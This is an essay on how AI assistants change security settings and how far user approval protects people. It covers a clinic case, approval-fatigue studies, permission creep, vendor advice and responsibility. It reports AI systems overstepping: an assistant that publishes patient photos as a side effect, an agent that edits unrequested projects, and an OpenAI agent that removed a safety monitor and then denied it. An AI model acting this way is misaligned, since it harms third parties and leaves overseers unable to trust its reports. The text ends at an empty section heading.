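Three questions can test whether a user understands a setting: what does it do, when should it be different, and how can it be undone? Suppose someone had asked the clinic's owner these questions just before the click.

If asked what the change does, the owner would have said that it makes the photos load, which is true but leaves out that strangers could load them too. The owner knew the most important fact for deciding when the setting should be different, that patients' pictures are private, but had no reason to connect it with this change. If asked how to undo the change, the owner might have answered "ask the assistant to put it back". That would restore the setting but would not remove any copies people had made in the meantime.

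The owner did not understand what they were approving, but they didn't need to learn how cloud storage works. A single sentence of warning, "anyone on the internet will be able to open these pictures", would probably have led them to refuse.

A user can also seem to pass a test of understanding by repeating the assistant's explanation, but this is harder when the question is about a new case. An owner who can explain why the same rule would suit pictures of the waiting room but not a folder of invoices understands more than its wording. Few people will want to take such a test for screen brightness, and the model of checking effort suggests they don't need to.

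### What developers say they do

Phone makers had this problem long before AI agents did. Android used to show users an app's permissions when they installed it. According to *Bayesian Evaluation of User App Choices in the Presence of Risk Communication* (2020), Felt and colleagues found in 2012 that only 17% of participants paid attention to the list. *Privacy Leakage in Mobile Computing* (2014) gives the same figure for a 2012 study of 308 users and adds that only 3% understood what the permissions covered and implied. Android later switched to asking for permission when an app needs access.

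Coding agents also ask for approval when they are about to act, but often for a command they have just written. Two studies from autumn 2026 examined how people answer these requests. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions. Of these, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% that they skim them, and 20.6% that they approve by default. When asked more generally, 70.1% said they pay close attention to permissions. So at least 24 people said they pay close attention but did not say they read requests carefully.

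A third of the respondents had become less careful with requests over time. One interviewee stopped caring once the requests all looked alike. Another said having to click every ten seconds defeats the point of being faster. Some of the skimming is sensible, because 76.6% said they look more closely at requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges, but this means a request gets a careful reading only if it looks risky.

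*From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 203 developers in August and September, after almost two-thirds of the submissions were discarded as incomplete, duplicate, rushed or suspicious. Of these developers, 64% often approved at least one of seven types of action without close review. For individual types, the share ranged from 21% for reading passwords and other sensitive files to 36% for using the internet or connected tools. Among developers who carefully reviewed the agent's code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67% of the rest, a difference that could be due to chance.

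Only 20% logged or audited what their agents had done. For settings, this may matter more than the approvals. A command that opens a port or a bucket may leave no trace in the code, so a developer who reviews only the code might never find out.

Developers who had heard of a security or privacy problem with agents were more likely to approve actions without close review. Seventy percent of them often did so for at least one type of action, compared with 43% of the others. The gap remained after Wu and colleagues controlled for how often and how long people had used agents. They suggest that these developers may watch the agent work instead and step in when something goes wrong.

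That is one of four hypotheses they leave for others to test. The other three are that people review less closely as requests pile up in a session, that tiring supervision leads people to approve code they don't fully understand, and that previews of an action's effects would improve decisions. A survey taken at one point in time can't establish any of the four.

Both studies rely on volunteers' self-reports, so careless approval may be more common than the results indicate. But Wu and colleagues point out that it can be reasonable to approve a familiar, low-risk command without checking it closely.

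### What usage records show

Anthropic has observed that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission requests. It is hard to tell from this figure alone how careful they are, because most of the requests may have been harmless.

Requests that users should refuse are more revealing. Anthropic paid 1,053 testers to work on coding tasks and, once in each session, replaced the text of a request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more requests.

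The testers worked in a test environment with none of their own files at risk, so people protecting their own systems may do better. Anthropic was also arguing for its automated check, which blocked 89% of the same commands. The fall over a session fits the hypothesis about requests piling up, but the testers who got past 50 requests may have been those who clicked fastest.

An organisation could run a similar test on its own staff. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) recommends planting harmless but wrong proposals, which the system blocks before they take effect, and recording how long reviewers take and how often they edit or reject a proposal. If approval is a formality, the agent has more autonomy in practice than the organisation's policy gives it.

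Claude Code's users are much more likely to reject a plan, the agent's outline of what it intends to do, than a command. They reject 39% of plans. Perhaps plans are easier to judge because they are closer to what the user wants. But users may reject a plan just to ask for a different approach, so the figure does not show that they would spot a dangerous one.

Users can also let the agent run and stop it when they see a problem. According to Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), people with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code act without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. Interruptions also increased, from 5% of turns (single stretches of the agent's work) among new users to around 9% among experienced users. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each step to watching and intervening.

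*SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) provides a partly independent check. It covers almost 18,000 sessions from developers who share their logs, though about 69% of the data comes from Claude Code. Users interrupted the agent in 4.5% of turns and pushed back in other ways, such as correcting it or reporting a failure, in 45.7%.

These users object often, but mostly to mistakes they can see. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 65% had stepped in because the agent misunderstood the task, and only 34% because it was about to run a risky or destructive command. Watching would not have helped the clinic's owner, because the photos appeared as requested.

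### How permissions widen

Many agents offer to remember an answer, with a choice such as "always allow". Wang, Li and Tian (2026), in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, reviewed 21 agent products and found that such grants only widen what an agent may do, with no principled way to narrow it again. A user may be able to delete a permission by hand, but has little reason to if it causes no visible trouble.

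Products differ greatly in how much they restrict an agent at the start. Wang and colleagues contrast Aider, which puts no barrier around the agent, with Codex, which runs it in a container without network access. This difference shrinks if users' approvals accumulate.

Suppose an agent can take 20 kinds of action. A cautious user starts by requiring approval for all of them, and a relaxed user for half. Each time the agent asks, either user has a one-in-ten chance of choosing "always allow", and neither ever withdraws a permission. Once each kind of action has come up 20 times, the cautious user will on average have allowed about 88% of them and the relaxed user about 94%, so the gap between them will have shrunk from 50 percentage points to about 6.

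For actions that have come up only twice, the shares are 19% and about 60%, so a strict start still protects against rare actions, such as changing who can open a clinic's storage. But the protection lasts only if each permission is narrow.

Anthropic reports that, as of June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that lets it run certain shell commands without asking. At least 48% of those users had a rule that permits any command, or one that permits a language interpreter such as Python. The two are nearly equivalent, because an interpreter will run whatever program the agent writes. A user who allows Python so that the agent can run test scripts without asking may also be allowing it to change a storage bucket, which the user never thought about. A quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks switched off.

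Anthropic's automatic mode is a partial exception to the one-way movement. It suspends the broadest rules until the user leaves that mode.

Users can also give an agent much more access than a task requires. One of Salerno and colleagues' interviewees gave an agent access to a whole workspace so that it could change one project, and it changed others too. The permissions allowed those changes, but the interviewee hadn't asked for them.

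Some researchers want agents to use a person's past answers to learn when to ask for approval. *Hedwig* (2026) describes a prototype that learns from which commands a developer approves or rejects, and from the developer's edits to its proposals and corrections to its plans. Salerno and colleagues warn that repeated approval may reflect fatigue or a deadline instead of a preference. An agent that learned mainly from approvals could then ask least often when its user was most tired. Corrections are better evidence of what users want, since people rarely make them by reflex. Hedwig's developers have not yet run a controlled study with users.

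### Confidence and security

Studies of programmers give little support for the idea that people approve with little checking because they are good at noticing trouble. In 2023, Perry and colleagues found that people with an AI assistant often wrote less secure code and were more overconfident about it, according to the summary in *Factors Influencing the Quality of AI-Generated Code* (2026). Some habits helped, such as giving the assistant more context and rephrasing requests.

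Later work suggests that the assistant may not be the main cause of the overconfidence. In *Understanding the Impact of AI Code Assistants on Security API Usage* (2026), programmers did two security tasks with or without GitHub's Copilot. Nobody produced a fully secure solution, yet most were confident that they had. Fewer people recognised their code as insecure when they had Copilot (one versus three on one task, two versus five on the other), but the difference was not statistically significant. With numbers this small, the study could easily have missed a real effect.

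Experience does not guarantee protection either. *The Impact of AI-Assisted Development on Software Security* (2026), a study of programmers using Google's Gemini, found that those who reported previous security experience tended to write less secure code. The paper suggests overconfidence as a possible explanation.

Distrust does not necessarily lead to checking either. Most participants in *From Preventive to Reactive* (2026) said they did not fully trust AI with security-sensitive work. When the researchers watched 14 of them code, none mentioned security in their first prompt, and only two caught a security problem that nobody had pointed out.

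*Insecure by design?*, a January 2026 briefing paper by Glas, Nirschl and colleagues, led from the University of Regensburg, reviews the subject but reports no new experiment. It repeats Perry's result and cites interviews by Klemmer and colleagues (2024) with developers who were more confident of catching flaws than their performance justified. Glas and colleagues also write that experienced developers are generally more aware of the risks. This may be true even if the Gemini result holds up, since someone can know that AI code is often insecure and still believe they would notice the flaws.

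In real projects, users' acceptance of code is also a poor guide to its security. Baumann and colleagues found that users kept 65% of the agent's code when it wrote nearly all the code, compared with 56% when they shared the writing with it. Users may have kept more because they looked less closely. Better work is an unlikely explanation, at least for security, because a security scanner found about 3.2 times as many new problems per line in the agent-written code as in the shared code.

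### Remedies and how far anyone has tried them

One proposal is to let people set rules in advance, when nothing is urgent. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested this with 113 people from outside the software industry, who are more like the clinic's owner than developers are. They supervised an assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond the assigned task, such as buying a lounge pass or reading private messages.

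One group approved or refused every action. For another, a model let eight routine actions through and referred ten to the user, including all seven that exceeded the task. The last group first chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of spending, sending, deleting and private data.

| | Approve every action | Model filters the questions | Own rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
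| Questions per person | 18 | 10 | 10.9 |
| Excess actions approved when asked | 40% | 46% | 67% |
| Excess actions blocked overall | 60% | 54% | 40% |

The people with their own rules got the least protection. They had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which put off most decisions, and then they usually said yes. Yan's data don't show why they agreed more often than the others. Perhaps writing rules made them feel they had already dealt with the danger. Participants in all three groups reported feeling in control.

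Only the difference between the rules group and the group that approved everything remained statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Some of the approvals may also have been well considered. For example, about nine in ten of the people asked agreed to a call to the airport to confirm a flight, which counts as excess only because nobody had requested it.

The experiment also offers evidence on asking fewer but more important questions. The model's filter removed eight of the 18 questions and kept every one that mattered, yet people did not refuse more often. However, the study took only about 11 minutes, so fatigue had little time to build up. The filter might help more over a working day.

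Plain wording was no cure either. Everyone saw a description in ordinary language of what each action involved, including any data, recipient or amount.

Some companies have gone further and replaced most approval requests with an automated check. In *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review*, Gomes and McPeak write that Cursor, which makes another coding agent, did this because people stop reading carefully after enough requests, which is much the same reason Anthropic gives. At Anthropic, the check intervened when someone asked Claude for read-only access to billing and Claude tried to use a role with full administrative control. The user avoided a bad setting without having to understand it, but only by relying on the judgment of the agent's maker. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves, although its testers did badly at this kind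 of task.

Previews would show users what an action will change before it happens. Wu and colleagues found that developers who inspect diffs (line-by-line comparisons of old and new files) were less likely to approve without scrutiny changes to production settings and three other kinds of action. But careful people may both inspect diffs and scrutinize actions, so the benefit of previews remains a hypothesis. For the clinic, the trial with one harmless picture in a logged-out browser would have served as a preview.

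Based on their interviews and survey, Salerno and colleagues suggest that requests also state whether and how the user can undo an action. They did not test this suggestion.

Confirming the goal first is another untested proposal from Wu and colleagues, although 57% of the developers in their study wanted agents to pause when instructions were ambiguous. Salerno and colleagues cite a study by Zhou and colleagues in which 48 participants preferred confirming steps during a task to confirming only at the end. Wang and colleagues cite an experiment by Vijayvargiya and colleagues in which clarifying questions improved agents' success on underspecified tasks by up to 74%. These results concern preferences and task success, not whether people understood what they approved.

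Still, a question about the goal, such as who should see the photos, asks for something the user already knows.

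## Conflicts between vendor advice, the user's intent and safety

If the clinic's assistant had asked who should see the photos, the answer would have led it to expiring links, which suit the owner and the patients and follow the cloud provider's advice. A good question does not resolve every conflict, however. A student may know that their laptop's maker recommends keeping the firewall on, understand why, and still want it off.

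In such a conflict, an assistant could follow the vendor's baseline, carry out the user's instruction as worded, serve the aim behind it, or refuse to go below a safety minimum. There are serious arguments for each approach, and the same one doesn't have to apply to every setting.

### Following the vendor's baseline

A vendor has seen its product fail for thousands of customers, while the user has seen one installation, which the assistant may know only from a few sentences. The vendor's baseline is also public, so a colleague can check whether a server matches it. It is also hard to persuade an assistant to abandon a fixed rule. An assistant that never departs from the baseline will leave a port shut even if a web page contains an attacker's hidden request to open it.

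Advice can stay in circulation after the reasons for it no longer hold. For years, organisations made their staff change passwords every few months so that a stolen password would soon stop working. Many people responded by choosing simpler passwords and changing them predictably, for example by raising the number at the end. NIST, whose guidance many organisations copy, advised against forced routine changes in 2017 and prohibited them in 2025, though it still requires a change when there are signs of theft. Plenty of text written before 2017 recommends the old rule, and an assistant may have learned from it.

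Advice can also be sound but not worth following. Cormac Herley, a security researcher at Microsoft, argued in 2009 that people who ignore security advice are often behaving rationally, because the advice takes a little time from everyone while the attack it prevents hits only a few. If an extra sign-in step takes each of a company's 1,000 employees a minute a day, it takes nearly 3,700 hours over a year of 220 working days. If it prevents one incident a year that would take 500 hours to clean up, it takes about seven times as many hours as it saves. The comparison changes if the incident would also expose customers' records, because the 500 hours don't include the customers' losses.

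Some recommendations mainly benefit the vendor. The maker of a photo editor might advise customers to leave usage data collection on. The data may help the company fix crashes, which benefits everyone, but it may also help the company decide which customers to offer a more expensive plan. An assistant that treats all official advice alike will present commercially motivated advice with the same authority as security advice.

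A defender of baselines can sensibly reply that the assistant should follow advice only when it is current, concerns security and places a reasonable burden on the user. To apply these limits, the assistant has to judge the advice, which requires knowing something about the user.

### Following the instruction or the aim behind it

Doing exactly what the user asks respects their right to decide. It also makes the assistant easy to check, since anyone can compare the request with the change, and it keeps the assistant from acting on its own theories about the user. Someone who wants a firewall off for ten minutes may have a good reason they don't feel like explaining.

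Instructions leave a lot out. OpenAI (2025) gives the example of a user who says "clean up my desktop" and an assistant that deletes all the files. The clinic's owner reported a fault but gave no instruction about storage, so the assistant had none to follow literally. A literalist can answer that the assistant should ask whenever its instructions don't cover the situation, but it still has to notice that they don't.

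Literalism works better as a limit on what the assistant may change. An assistant that changed only what the user had mentioned would have had to ask about the public-access block separately, instead of treating it as part of the repair.

Most people expect a competent helper to serve their aim. A user who says "turn off the firewall" because the printer doesn't respond wants to print, and would usually be just as happy with an exception for the printer. OpenAI has moved its guidance in this direction. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* says that models increasingly need to "go beyond just interpreting the specific instructions they receive".

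The assistant may guess wrong, or its guess may replace a decision the user would have liked to make. People also have several aims at once. The clinic's owner wanted the gallery to work and patients' pictures to stay private, but mentioned only the gallery, which was causing trouble. An assistant can ask the user to confirm its guess, but some users will say yes without reading.

### Enforcing a safety minimum

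A safety minimum is a set of changes that the assistant will not make, however the user phrases the request. Its defenders can point out that Anthropic's paid testers rarely refused a clearly dangerous command. Consent is also a weak safeguard when the user is tired. Defenders can also point to people like the clinic's patients, who aren't in the conversation and can't object, so the user's consent doesn't protect them.

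One objection to the minimum is that the assistant's maker often sets it, and the patients may never have heard of that company. A ban on public buckets would also stop a photographer who wants a public gallery. A user whom the assistant refuses can usually make the change by hand, perhaps following a forum post that contains no warning. Models may also be wrong about what is dangerous, because they tend to favor well-known controls.

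The best reply is to keep the minimum small and tie it to harm. A rule against publishing other people's private records would allow the photographer's gallery, which a rule against public buckets would block. The narrower rule takes more judgment, however, because the assistant has to recognise private records. An organisation that doesn't want to depend on that judgment can enforce its limits in the cloud account.

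### How well a model can stand in for the user

An assistant must make better decisions than the user would by clicking, both to serve the user's aim and to protect them from mistakes. Groschupp, Lain and colleagues (2025), researchers from ETH Zurich and Huawei, tested this with phone permissions in *Can LLMs Make (Personalized) Access Control Decisions?*. They recruited 307 smartphone users in the United States and Britain. Each participant first described in their own words how they felt about sharing personal information, as if setting up an automatic permission assistant. Participants then answered requests from popular Android apps for access to their calendar, camera, contacts, location, microphone or photos. They made 14,682 decisions, excluding answers such as "not sure".

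Some requests included only the app's name and the permission. Others included a scenario, and for 12 of the 27 scenarios the researchers set an expected answer. For example, a phone should allow camera access when someone has just tried to take a picture, and refuse a request unrelated to the app's purpose. People allowed 92% of the necessary requests but refused only 55% of the clearly unneeded ones. Groschupp and colleagues suggest that people trusted the apps because they were well known.

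Six models then answered the same requests without any information about the person. They matched the majority's choice on 75% to 86% of the tasks, depending on the model, and all six allowed every necessary request. They differed on the six unnecessary ones. GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 refused them all, while Grok 3 and DeepSeek-V3 each refused three, one fewer than the majority of users did. Some models accepted a plausible excuse, such as the claim that a booking app needs the user's location because it offers a location-based service. These models are no longer the newest, but the spread between them shows that how well a safety minimum protects users depends on the model that applies it.

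AI models match the majority's decision more easily than an individual's. Without any personal information, GPT-4o agreed with individual decisions 66% of the time. Adding the person's own statement raised this to 70%, while Mistral Medium 3 improved only from 67% to 70%. The effect varied widely between people, with agreement rising by as much as 55 percentage points for some and falling by as much as 33 for others.

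To find out why, the researchers looked at the ten people whom personalisation helped most and the ten it hurt most. The first group tended to hold strong views and act on them, such as the person who grants apps whatever they request. Some in the second group had written that they were relaxed and then refused requests, or the reverse. This is a problem for anyone who wants an assistant to serve the user's aim, because it isn't clear whether the user's statement or clicks are better evidence of that aim.

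GPT-4o's own tendencies also persisted after personalisation. For 31 of the requests without a scenario, more than two-thirds of users said no. Without personalisation, GPT-4o refused 28 of these and allowed three. With users' statements added, it refused the 28 about 91% of the time on average and the other three only 35% of the time. If GPT-4o had been able to infer from the statements what these users wanted, it should have refused most of the time in both groups. Groschupp and colleagues did not study the effect systematically, and three requests are very few, but the result is what one would expect if a model falls back on its defaults when it lacks information about a user.

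Personalisation can also make decisions less safe. On the clearly unneeded requests, the share of cases in which Mistral allowed something the person had refused rose from 4.4% without the person's general statements to 8.8% with them. A general statement about being happy to share can evidently override the caution the same person would show in a particular case.

The researchers also tried letting GPT-4o allow a request only when it was fully confident but refuse one at a much lower level of confidence, with the remaining requests left to the user. With these thresholds, it decided 64% of the requests and never allowed anything the person had refused. But in 30% of its decisions, it refused something the person had allowed. On a real phone, some of those refusals would stop features from working until somebody found the right setting.

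### Correction or persuasion

Participants also saw up to eight of GPT-4o's personalised decisions, with its reasons, and said whether they agreed. In 611 cases, the model's decision to allow or deny a request differed from the participant's initial choice. After reading the reasons, participants agreed with the model in 49% of these cases, disagreed in 42% and were unsure in the rest. They accepted the model's decision 60% of the time when it denied a request they had allowed, but only 27% of the time when it allowed a request they had denied.

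Groschupp and colleagues acknowledge that these figures cannot show whether the model was right or merely convincing. The gap between 60% and 27% does show that people were not agreeing with whatever they read. It is weaker evidence that the model's refusals were correct, because refusing had no practical consequences in the study, such as an app no longer working. People who have just answered dozens of questions about permissions may also lean towards caution.

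The requests with an expected answer are a better guide. On the unneeded ones, the personalised GPT-4o gave the expected refusal 87% of the time, compared with 55% for users. When model and user disagreed, the model gave the expected answer in 85% of cases, yet people who read its reasons on such requests sided with it only 53% of the time. On the necessary requests, the corresponding figures were 89% and 36%. The comparison is rough because the feedback covers only a sample of the decisions, but it suggests that people often rejected good advice. Some may have had good reason to, since a person who denies an app the microphone after tapping the call button may not want to make calls with it.

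The reasons people gave are consistent with this. Those who changed from denying to allowing most often said that the model had considered how the app works, which suggests they had learned something from it. Those who kept denying most often complained that it had ignored their personal views.

When participants changed their minds about the unneeded requests, many were probably correcting a mistake. Requests that depend on taste have no outside standard, so a change of mind is about the only evidence available. It would be better evidence if it lasted, which the researchers could have checked by asking again a week later. They could also have shown some participants equally fluent reasons for the opposite decision. If just as many had changed their minds, the reasons would have been persuading people whether or not they were right.

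The paper's overall estimate that GPT-4o decided correctly 79% to 99% of the time depends on whose judgment settles disagreements between the model and the user. For unneeded requests, the estimate is 79% if participants' later opinions settle them and 93% if the expected answers do. Both figures also count a decision as correct whenever the user made the same one. Based on the paper's numbers, the model and user both allowed a request they should have refused in about 7% of cases, and these count as correct.

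### What OpenAI and Anthropic ask of their models

OpenAI and Anthropic have both published how they want their models to treat a user's wishes. OpenAI rewrote its document, the Model Spec, on 29 October 2026. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) lists the Model Spec's five core values as faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care.

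OpenAI calls faithfulness to intent the foundation, but does not want it to excuse guessing. The company warns against a model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants", in a passage Mowshowitz quotes in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026). GPT may point out consequences the user has overlooked and help them reconsider, for instance before they send an angry email, but it may not treat its prediction of what they will eventually decide as a decision they have already made. Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, takes this to mean that the model should warn people and then let them make their own mistakes.

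According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*, most of OpenAI's rules are defaults that users and developers can change, and firm limits apply only where people need protection. In the previous version of the rulebook, users had to override some defaults explicitly, while context was enough for others. For example, a request to talk like a realistic pirate lifted the guideline against swearing. Mowshowitz finds this ranking essentially unchanged.

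Users can now override OpenAI's rule that a model must control and communicate the side effects of its actions, which they previously couldn't do. They still have to override it explicitly. Opening the clinic's bucket was a side effect of fixing a gallery, and the user's complaint that "the photos don't load" didn't override the rule.

*OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (Cornelißen, 2026) explains that preferences the model infers must never override explicit instructions of equal or higher rank. The model also should not treat a one-off request as a standing preference unless the user says so. Someone who once opened a folder for an afternoon has therefore not asked for open folders in general. When a matter is unclear, sensitive or expensive, the model should state its assumption or ask. In OpenAI's example, an agent that automatically pays invoices asks before paying one with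 changed bank details.

Anthropic relies less on ranked rules. Mowshowitz contrasts OpenAI's principles of action with the emphasis on character and virtue in *Claude's Constitution*, which Anthropic treats as the final authority on its vision for Claude. The text released in January 2026 asks Claude to respect people's right to make decisions within their own purview. Claude should point out when a course of action seems mistaken, but leave the final decision to the person. If someone wants help with a legal activity that would endanger only themselves, Claude should generally lean towards their autonomy.

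Businesses that build on Claude can adjust its default behaviour within Anthropic's limits, and their users can adjust it further within the limits the business sets. Anthropic wants Claude to look harder at requests to loosen its behaviour than at requests to be more careful. An assistant that treated settings the same way would make a storage bucket private immediately but ask before making one public.

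When a setting affects only the user, both companies broadly want the assistant to say what could go wrong and then do as the user asks. Settings that affect other people are harder. Patients' faces are outside the owner's purview, and OpenAI wants its models to consider foreseeable consequences and the people affected. But general principles can hardly specify how likely or how serious a harm must be before the assistant stops helping. Mowshowitz complains that many of OpenAI's new examples have answers that are obvious for several reasons, so they teach little about difficult cases. The invoice example seems to be one of these, since almost anyone would want the agent to ask.

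Both companies also admit that their models do not always behave as described. Constantin notes that a week before the new Spec appeared, OpenAI disclosed that one of its agents had removed a safety monitor and then denied doing so.

### Four cases

To judge a setting, an assistant needs to know who would be harmed, whether that harm is reversible, what the user knows, and whether another setting would achieve the same aim. It makes sense to look for another setting first, because a good one can resolve the conflict.

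| Request | Who bears the harm | Whether anyone can undo it | What the user knows | Another setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open the clinic's storage to fix the gallery | Patients | The setting, yes; copies of the photos, no | That the photos are private, but not that the change publishes them | Expiring links |
| Switch off the firewall on one's own laptop | Mostly the laptop's owner | Yes, unless an intruder has got in meanwhile | What they want to run, perhaps not who else is on the network | An exception for one program |
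| Turn off a vendor's data collection | The vendor, which loses some data; the user, if collection stays on | The setting, yes; data already sent, perhaps not | What they want to keep private, but seldom what the vendor collects | Crash reports only, if the vendor offers that |
| Remove the second factor from a shared login | Anyone whose details are in the account | The setting, yes; stolen details, no | Who needs access, perhaps not how attackers use stolen passwords | Separate accounts, or codes that several people can generate |

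In the clinic's case, the assistant should propose expiring links. If the owner prefers the quicker fix, it should decline to publish the photos, because the owner cannot consent for the patients. The owner could still open the bucket by hand, but would at least know that this makes the photos public.

The answer would be different if some patients had signed forms agreeing to appear in before-and-after pictures on the clinic's public pages. The assistant could then help publish those pictures, because the people who bear the risk would have accepted it. It should put them in a separate bucket so that the public access rule doesn't apply to other patients' pictures.

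The student with the firewall wants a housemate to join a game that runs on the student's laptop. The assistant should offer to add an exception for the game, which would be enough. If the student still wants the whole firewall off, the assistant should explain that other devices on the same network may be able to reach the laptop, offer to turn the firewall back on that evening, and turn it off. Refusing would achieve little, because the student can turn the firewall off in the laptop's settings.

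Sometimes following the literal instruction is best. If the student wants to know whether the firewall is blocking the game, turning it off for a minute is a quick test, whereas an exception that fails might only mean that the exception was set up incorrectly. But if the laptop belongs to an employer, the student may not have the right to decide, and the harm could spread to the employer's files. The assistant should then stay within the employer's rules and suggest asking whoever is responsible for them.

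A user's direct request to turn off data collection creates little conflict. The decision belongs to the user, and the worst result is usually that the vendor takes longer to find a bug. The assistant should make the change and mention any feature that will stop working.

The assistant's task is harder if the user says only "use the recommended settings". Taken literally, that includes the vendor's advice to share data. The user more likely wanted a program that is safe and works well, so the assistant should apply the security recommendations and ask about the data. It has an extra reason to ask if its own maker also makes the program, since that company would benefit if the preset were left alone. Some data collection does protect the user. For example, a virus scanner may send suspicious files to its vendor, which uses them to recognise new attacks. The assistant should explain this before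 turning the collection off, and let the user decide.

Six volunteers at a small charity share one account for its mailing list. The second factor sends a code to the coordinator's phone, so the others are locked out whenever the coordinator is unavailable. The coordinator asks an assistant to remove the second factor. The vendor advises against this, and in this case its advice also protects the people on the list. A shared password is especially likely to leak, since six people have to store it and each volunteer who leaves still knows it.

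Separate accounts would solve the problem and also show who had deleted what. But the vendor may charge for each account, and would then profit from its own advice to create them, and a charity may reasonably refuse to pay. A cheaper option is a password manager that lets all six volunteers generate the codes. This is less secure than separate accounts, because anyone who breaks into one volunteer's password manager gets both the password and the codes. It still stops an attacker who has only the password.

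If the coordinator rejects that too, what the assistant should do depends on what the account holds. If it holds only a calendar of public events, the assistant should warn the coordinator and remove the second factor, because an intruder could do little more than fill the calendar with nonsense, and a volunteer could restore it from a copy. If the account lists people who have asked the charity for help with their debts, the assistant should leave the second factor on and help the volunteers set up the shared codes.

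## Responsibility: who answers for a bad setting

Suppose the charity's coordinator removes the second factor by hand, and an intruder then copies the list of people in debt. The question of who is responsible may mean who caused the harm, who had a duty to prevent it, who deserves blame or who owes compensation. The answers often differ. The intruder caused the loss most directly and deserves most of the blame, but will probably never pay compensation. The coordinator had a duty to protect the list. The charity may owe compensation even if it had told the coordinator not to remove the second factor, much as a company usually pays when one of its drivers hits a parked car.

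### The four parties in the clinic case

| Party | Part in causing the exposure | Duty to prevent it | Blame | Compensation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud provider | Lets customers remove the block | Start with a safe setting and warn anyone who changes it | Little, since the block was on | Unlikely to owe any |
| Assistant's maker | Supplied the assistant that proposed and made the change | Test for such proposals and have the assistant state their effects | Depends on what it knew about the assistant's errors | Possible, but its terms may limit what the owner can recover |
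| Owner, as user | Accepted the proposal | Ask who could see pictures they knew were private | Some, and less if the request was vague | Depends on whether the clinic is a separate company |
| Clinic, as organisation | Gave the assistant full permissions | Keep patients' records confidential | Some, for having no second check on such changes | The most obvious party for patients to claim from |

The colleague never saw the proposal, so deserves no blame for its acceptance, but may have to help pay if the owner and colleague run the clinic as partners. The owner and the clinic therefore need separate rows.

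How much blame the assistant's maker deserves depends on facts the patients don't have. If the maker tested a few hundred similar requests and the assistant often opened the storage, releasing the assistant without a safeguard was careless. If careful tests didn't show this behavior, the maker helped cause the harm without doing much wrong. The assistant also helped cause the harm, but it has no money, and punishing it would do nothing for the patients.

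### Whether approval makes the owner responsible

Many people would say that the owner is to blame because the owner clicked yes. Spelled out, the argument is:

1. The owner approved the change.
2. Anyone who approves a change knows what it will do, or could easily have found out.
3. Anyone who approves a change controls whether it happens.
4. People are to blame for the harm a change does if they knew or could easily have found out what it would do, and could have stopped it.
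5. So the owner is to blame for the exposure.

People often approve changes they don't understand, so the premise about knowledge is false as a general claim. Whether this owner could easily have found out what the change would do depends on the wording of the request. A request to "allow anyone to read this bucket" would have given a strong hint to an owner who knew the photos were private. If the request said "update bucket policy to fix image access", the owner would first have had to realise there was something to ask about.

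The premise about control is true in that the owner could have stopped the change by saying no. *The responsibility gap* (Matthias, 2004), a paper on machines that learn, sets a higher standard. A responsible person must know the relevant facts and be able to choose freely from a suitable set of alternatives. The owner saw only two options, a public bucket and a broken gallery. But nobody was forcing a decision, and leaving the gallery broken for another day would have done little harm. The owner therefore had enough control to deserve some blame, though less than someone who had turned down expiring links.

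Even if every premise were true, the argument would not settle whether the other parties are also to blame. Those who use it to clear the maker assume that there is a fixed amount of blame, so that the owner's share reduces everyone else's. But we still blame a doctor who prescribes a dangerous dose, even when the pharmacist should have noticed it. A maker that knows from its own tests that people approve dangerous commands has little excuse for relying on a user's click as its only safeguard.

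When an assistant runs in an automatic mode, no person approves the change, so no one can be blamed for approving it. A critic would have to blame the owner for choosing that mode, or the maker for making it the default.

### When nobody seems to be responsible

Matthias argues that learning machines can cause harm for which nobody is justly responsible. With an ordinary product, the manual tells the operator what to expect, and the operator accepts responsibility by using the product accordingly. For example, someone who burns down their house with a candle is responsible for the fire, unless the candle exploded, in which case the manufacturer is responsible.

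In one of Matthias's examples, the elevators in an office tower adjust themselves to the traffic in the building. One day they leave an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and the missed meeting costs a lot of money. Nobody set the elevators to do this, and the manufacturer could not have predicted it, because the system had changed its own parameters since installation. Matthias calls the result a responsibility gap.

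Most language models don't keep learning in this way, since their makers fix the parameters before release. But they still can't foresee every answer, because each one also depends on the conversation and the user's files.

Other philosophers deny that there is a gap. Deborah Johnson argued in 2015 that people can prevent one by deciding in advance who will answer for a machine's errors. The maker of an assistant can know that some of its proposals will be bad without predicting which ones. It chose to release the product anyway, and a business that deploys it made a similar choice.

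Matthias partly anticipates this reply. A manufacturer might be responsible for selling such elevators without properly advertising the dangers, but Matthias treats that as separate from responsibility for the particular failure. Knowing that 97% of elevators run close to their best performance doesn't help either, in Matthias's view, because any given elevator could still fail.

This point is reasonable for blame over a single freak error, but much weaker for duties and compensation, where statistics are often what people need. A maker who knows that three proposals in a hundred go wrong can add a check and set money aside for the damage. Even for blame, the clinic's case leaves hardly any gap, because opening access too widely is a predictable way to repair an access fault.

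Matthias has a better argument against relying on the user to catch errors. One of the paper's examples is a program that looks for lung cancer in places without an experienced pathologist. Requiring an expert to verify each diagnosis would defeat the program's purpose, since it exists for places that have no expert. Many people likewise ask an assistant about storage rules because they have no expert to ask.

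### When the wrong person gets the blame

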